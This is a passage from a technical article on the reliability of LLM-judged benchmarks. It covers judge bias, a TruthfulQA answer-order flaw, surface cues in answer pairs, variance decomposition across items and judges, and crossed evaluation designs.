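Sun tentatively suggests that a longer answer gives a strict judge more chances to fail it, because a single false claim makes an answer untruthful under the rubric. But the longer revisions also tend to finish sentences that the first answers left incomplete, and many include remarks such as "Here is the revised answer". The data are not enough to separate these causes. It is also impossible to tell which judge is right, because no people marked the answers. The larger budget made the comparison between self-critique and greedy decoding unequal on every item, so every subsample has the same flaw.

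Even with a single judge, the wording of its instructions can change the score. Sun had a judge mark the same 100 greedy answers with three versions of the instructions, and the scores were 83%, 80% and 76%.

### When a judge's bias cancels

An LLM judge with the wrong standards can still be useful for comparisons. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had an LLM rate a model's answers before and after further training to measure whether the training had changed the model's behaviour. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel in such a comparison as long as they are the same both times.

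A judge's bias cancels out of the difference between a method and greedy decoding only if the method does not change whatever the judge is biased about. The results for TRACE-LD, the trained add-on, are consistent with this cancellation. Across four sets of marks, including a second run of the Llama judge, the greedy score ranged from 39.4% to 63.2%, but TRACE-LD's difference from it stayed between −2.3 and +1.0 points, and the interval for that difference included zero every time. Self-critique does not meet the condition, because it makes many answers longer and the judges react differently to longer answers. An evaluator rarely knows what a judge is biased about before trying a second one.

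### When the correct option is always A

Multiple-choice scoring has its own faults. Manik and Wang found that their prepared TruthfulQA file listed the correct option first in all 500 questions. A program that always answered "A" would have scored 100% on the file and on every subsample of it. Its score would have appeared perfectly stable, with a standard deviation and range of zero across subsamples.

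To repair the file, Manik and Wang shuffled the options in each question once, updated the correct letter to match, and used the same order for every model and prompt. After the shuffle, the correct letter was A in 119 of the 500 questions. Their instructions had allowed only the letters A to E, but some questions have more than five options, so they removed the limit and let the scoring program accept any letter. They also spread the correct answers in the worked examples evenly over A to D.

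The model Phi-4-Reasoning had looked almost perfect before the repair:

| | Original order, 238 questions | Shuffled, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering A | 100% | 23.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, question only | 99.6% | 10.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, asked to think step by step | 99.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, with worked examples | 100% | 0.6% |

The number of questions, the instructions and the scoring program changed along with the order, so the shuffle may not explain the whole drop. But no plausible draw of questions could explain a drop of 90 points or more. With worked examples, Phi-4-Reasoning went from first place to nearly last.

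Phi-4-Reasoning tends to write long reasoning instead of a single letter, so the scoring program may have picked up a stray "A" from the text rather than the model's answer. Its results on ARC-Challenge are consistent with this. The program found a letter in every reply but scored the model at only 28 to 30%, about the score expected on four-option questions if every answer were read as "A". More lenient scoring of the same replies gave 46 to 85%.

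An evaluator can catch this fault before running any model by scoring a program that always gives the same letter. Shuffling the answer options once stops a model's preference for certain positions from helping on every question, but it doesn't remove the preference. Asking each question with the options in several orders would show how often a model's answer depends on where the options appear.

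### Surface cues in the answers

A balanced answer key can still leak information if true and false answers are written differently. Namjoo and colleagues tested this on the 790 answer pairs in the binary version of TruthfulQA. They described each answer with six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it starts with one, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up the six numbers with fitted weights, to label each answer as true or false.

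Without access to the questions, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers in held-out pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the most useful cue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations.

Random subsampling does not weaken these cues. The classifier averaged 69.2% accuracy on random sets of 476 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The cues were about as strong in the subset that tinyBenchmarks selects.

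The leak in HaluEval QA is much stronger. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, so length alone identifies most of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues measured leakage by the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random true answer above a random false one, for which 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for HaluEval QA. On the 10,000 examples that the later benchmark HaluBench took from HaluEval QA, the AUC was 0.971.

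Namjoo and colleagues also pruned TruthfulQA. They scored each pair by how strongly its two answers differed in the ways that helped the classifier, removed the highest-scoring pair and refitted the classifier. They repeated these steps until the AUC was at most 0.53, then restored any removed pair that did not push the AUC back above 0.53. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time.

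The cues affect classifiers trained on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of several language models and tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer and had more negation and hedging. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on all 790 pairs and 45.0% after training on the pruned set. On 131 naturally written pairs, the two versions scored 63.4% and 61.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

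There is less evidence that the cues distort the scores of models that have not trained on the benchmark. The pruned set ranked 14 models much as an unlucky random subset would have. Correct answers to questions about misconceptions also often contain negation, so removing pairs that contain it may remove legitimate questions. The pruning covered only these six features, so other cues may remain. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that scored 83% on the binary version without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model can often identify a false statement without the question.

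### Why more questions do not average out the judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a formula for how much each source of error shrinks as an evaluation grows. A "system" here is a model with a particular prompt. When two systems share the same items and judges, the effects of hard items and strict judges cancel, and what remains is the variation that depends on the system:

σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_j n_r)

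This is the error variance of one system's average score over n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeated runs. The first term arises because some items suit some systems better. The second arises because some judges favour some systems, as Llama favoured self-critique's longer answers. The third covers a judge's reactions to one system's answers to particular items, and the last covers changes between repeated runs. The second term does not depend on the number of items, so an evaluator with one judge cannot reduce it by adding items.

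Anand estimated these components from about 350,000 scores on a scale of 0 to 5. One part of the study used nine judges, 42 systems and 42 items from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. In the table, the system-by-judge and repeated-run components are back-calculated from Anand's other results:

| Source of error | Component | One judge, 30 items | One judge, unlimited items | Two judges, 30 items |
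|---|---|---|---|---|
| System by item | 0.286 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| System by judge | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| System by item by judge | 0.267 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Repeated runs | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total error variance | | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Smallest significant gap (points out of 5) | | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The system-by-judge component is the smallest of the four, yet it makes up more than half of the error with one judge and 30 items. Adding a second judge reduces the error about as much as adding an unlimited number of items. With one judge and all 80 MT-Bench questions, a gap must reach 0.54 points to be significant. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than 0.54 points, with a median of 0.17.

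How much error a judge adds depends on the model and on what the evaluator asks it to do. Anand's nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With unlimited items and one judge, 60% of the variance in average MT-Bench scores would reflect real differences between systems. Restricting the pool to the six current judges raised that share to 80%. Giving all the judges MT-Bench's own instructions and scale, instead of a generic rubric, raised it from 62% to 80%. When judges chose the better of two answers, the share was 99%, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

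These components are for scores from 0 to 5 rather than truthfulness marks, so they can't be applied to TruthfulQA, but the formula can. With Sun's three judges, the measured effects of self-critique were +3.1, +2.7 and −3.9 points, which have a standard deviation of 3.9. If these judges are typical of those an evaluator might have chosen, the average effect on these 817 items is +0.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +10. The interval is wide because three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary.

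### How much too small the usual error bars are

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who use LLM judges usually account for sampling variability but not for uncertainty about the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the consequences on several tasks. Kaplan cites it as finding that standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, and a later version of the paper reports 53 to 70%. By the later figures, a correct interval would be about two to three times as wide as the usual one.

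More data can make such intervals less trustworthy. Messing had three LLM judges, each with five versions of the instructions, score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. He wanted to estimate the average result over all 15 combinations of judge and instructions. The 95% intervals that used one judge and one version contained that average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed each interval around the result for its own combination, which was not the average of all 15.

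Disagreement between judges over particular items, however, averages out as more items are added. When three judges decided whether answers to 141 hazardous prompts were safe, this kind of disagreement accounted for 44% of the variance, and the judges largely agreed on the overall rate. Messing's calculations therefore favoured doubling the number of items, but they also showed that relying on a single judge would increase the variance by 55%.

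On MMLU, which needs no judge, prompt wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance. Messing had excluded one wording, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error to 70%.

### The narrower question that resampling answers

Resampling the items still shows whether a smaller run with the same judge would have reproduced the full one. A company that will use one particular judge to filter its model's answers has no reason to average over others. Messing similarly says that the correct interval for an average over a fixed set of judges and prompts comes from holding them fixed and resampling only the matches.

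Before any correction for multiple comparisons, Sun's original interval supports only the narrow claim that self-critique raises the TruthfulQA score assigned by Llama-3.3-70B. Saying that self-critique makes the model more truthful goes further, because it implies that other competent judges would agree.

### Varying items, judges and prompts together

An evaluator who wants to make the broader claim can use a crossed design, in which every judge marks every answer under every version of the instructions. For self-critique and greedy decoding, it could work as follows:

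1. Draw 200 items, stratified by category.
2. Generate both methods' answers with the same token limit.
3. Choose three judges from different developers and write three versions of the judging instructions.
4. Collect all nine marks for each answer, or 3,600 marks in total.
5. Calculate the gap between the methods for each of the nine combinations, and report all nine.
6. Resample the items, keeping all the marks for an item together, to estimate the error from the choice of questions. Estimate the rest from the variation between judges and between versions of the instructions.

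Varying the prompt for the model under test takes more computation, because the model has to generate new answers. *ReliableEval*, by Lior, Habba and colleagues, describes a way to estimate how many rewordings are enough.

Sun's figures give a rough idea of what extra judges are worth. Suppose the gap varies between judges with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and the methods disagree on 14% of the items. Leaving out the effect of the instructions, the standard error of the gap for other questions and other judges is:

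| Design | Marks per method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one judge | 200 | 4.7 |
| 817 items, one judge | 817 | 4.1 |
| 200 items, three judges | 600 | 3.4 |
| 817 items, three judges | 2,451 | 2.6 |

Having three judges mark 200 items gives a more precise result than having one judge mark the whole bank, and it takes fewer marks and a quarter as many answers. The true variation between judges could easily be half or twice the estimated 3.9 points. The middle two rows would change order only if it were less than about 2.8 points.

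Messing and Anand also found that moderate designs work best. On the 141 hazardous prompts, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgements as the simplest design. Increasing this to five prompts and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many judgements as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 3%. For MT-Bench, Anand calculated that the best use of 120 marks per system is 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 is 108 items with ten judges. Repeating the same judgement was never worthwhile.

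A crossed design measures only the errors that differ between its judges or its prompts. If the correct option is always A, for example, the design cannot detect the resulting error, because the option order is the same for every judge and prompt. It also misses any bias that the judges share, which is more likely if they are closely related. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

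Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries that human experts had rated, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50. Reliability, the share of variance that reflects consistent differences between systems, rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation (tau) with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Detecting an error that all the judges share requires human marks on at least some of the answers. For self-critique, human marking could best start with the 408 longer revisions and their first answers, because Llama and Astra differ there by 14.5 points on the size of the effect.
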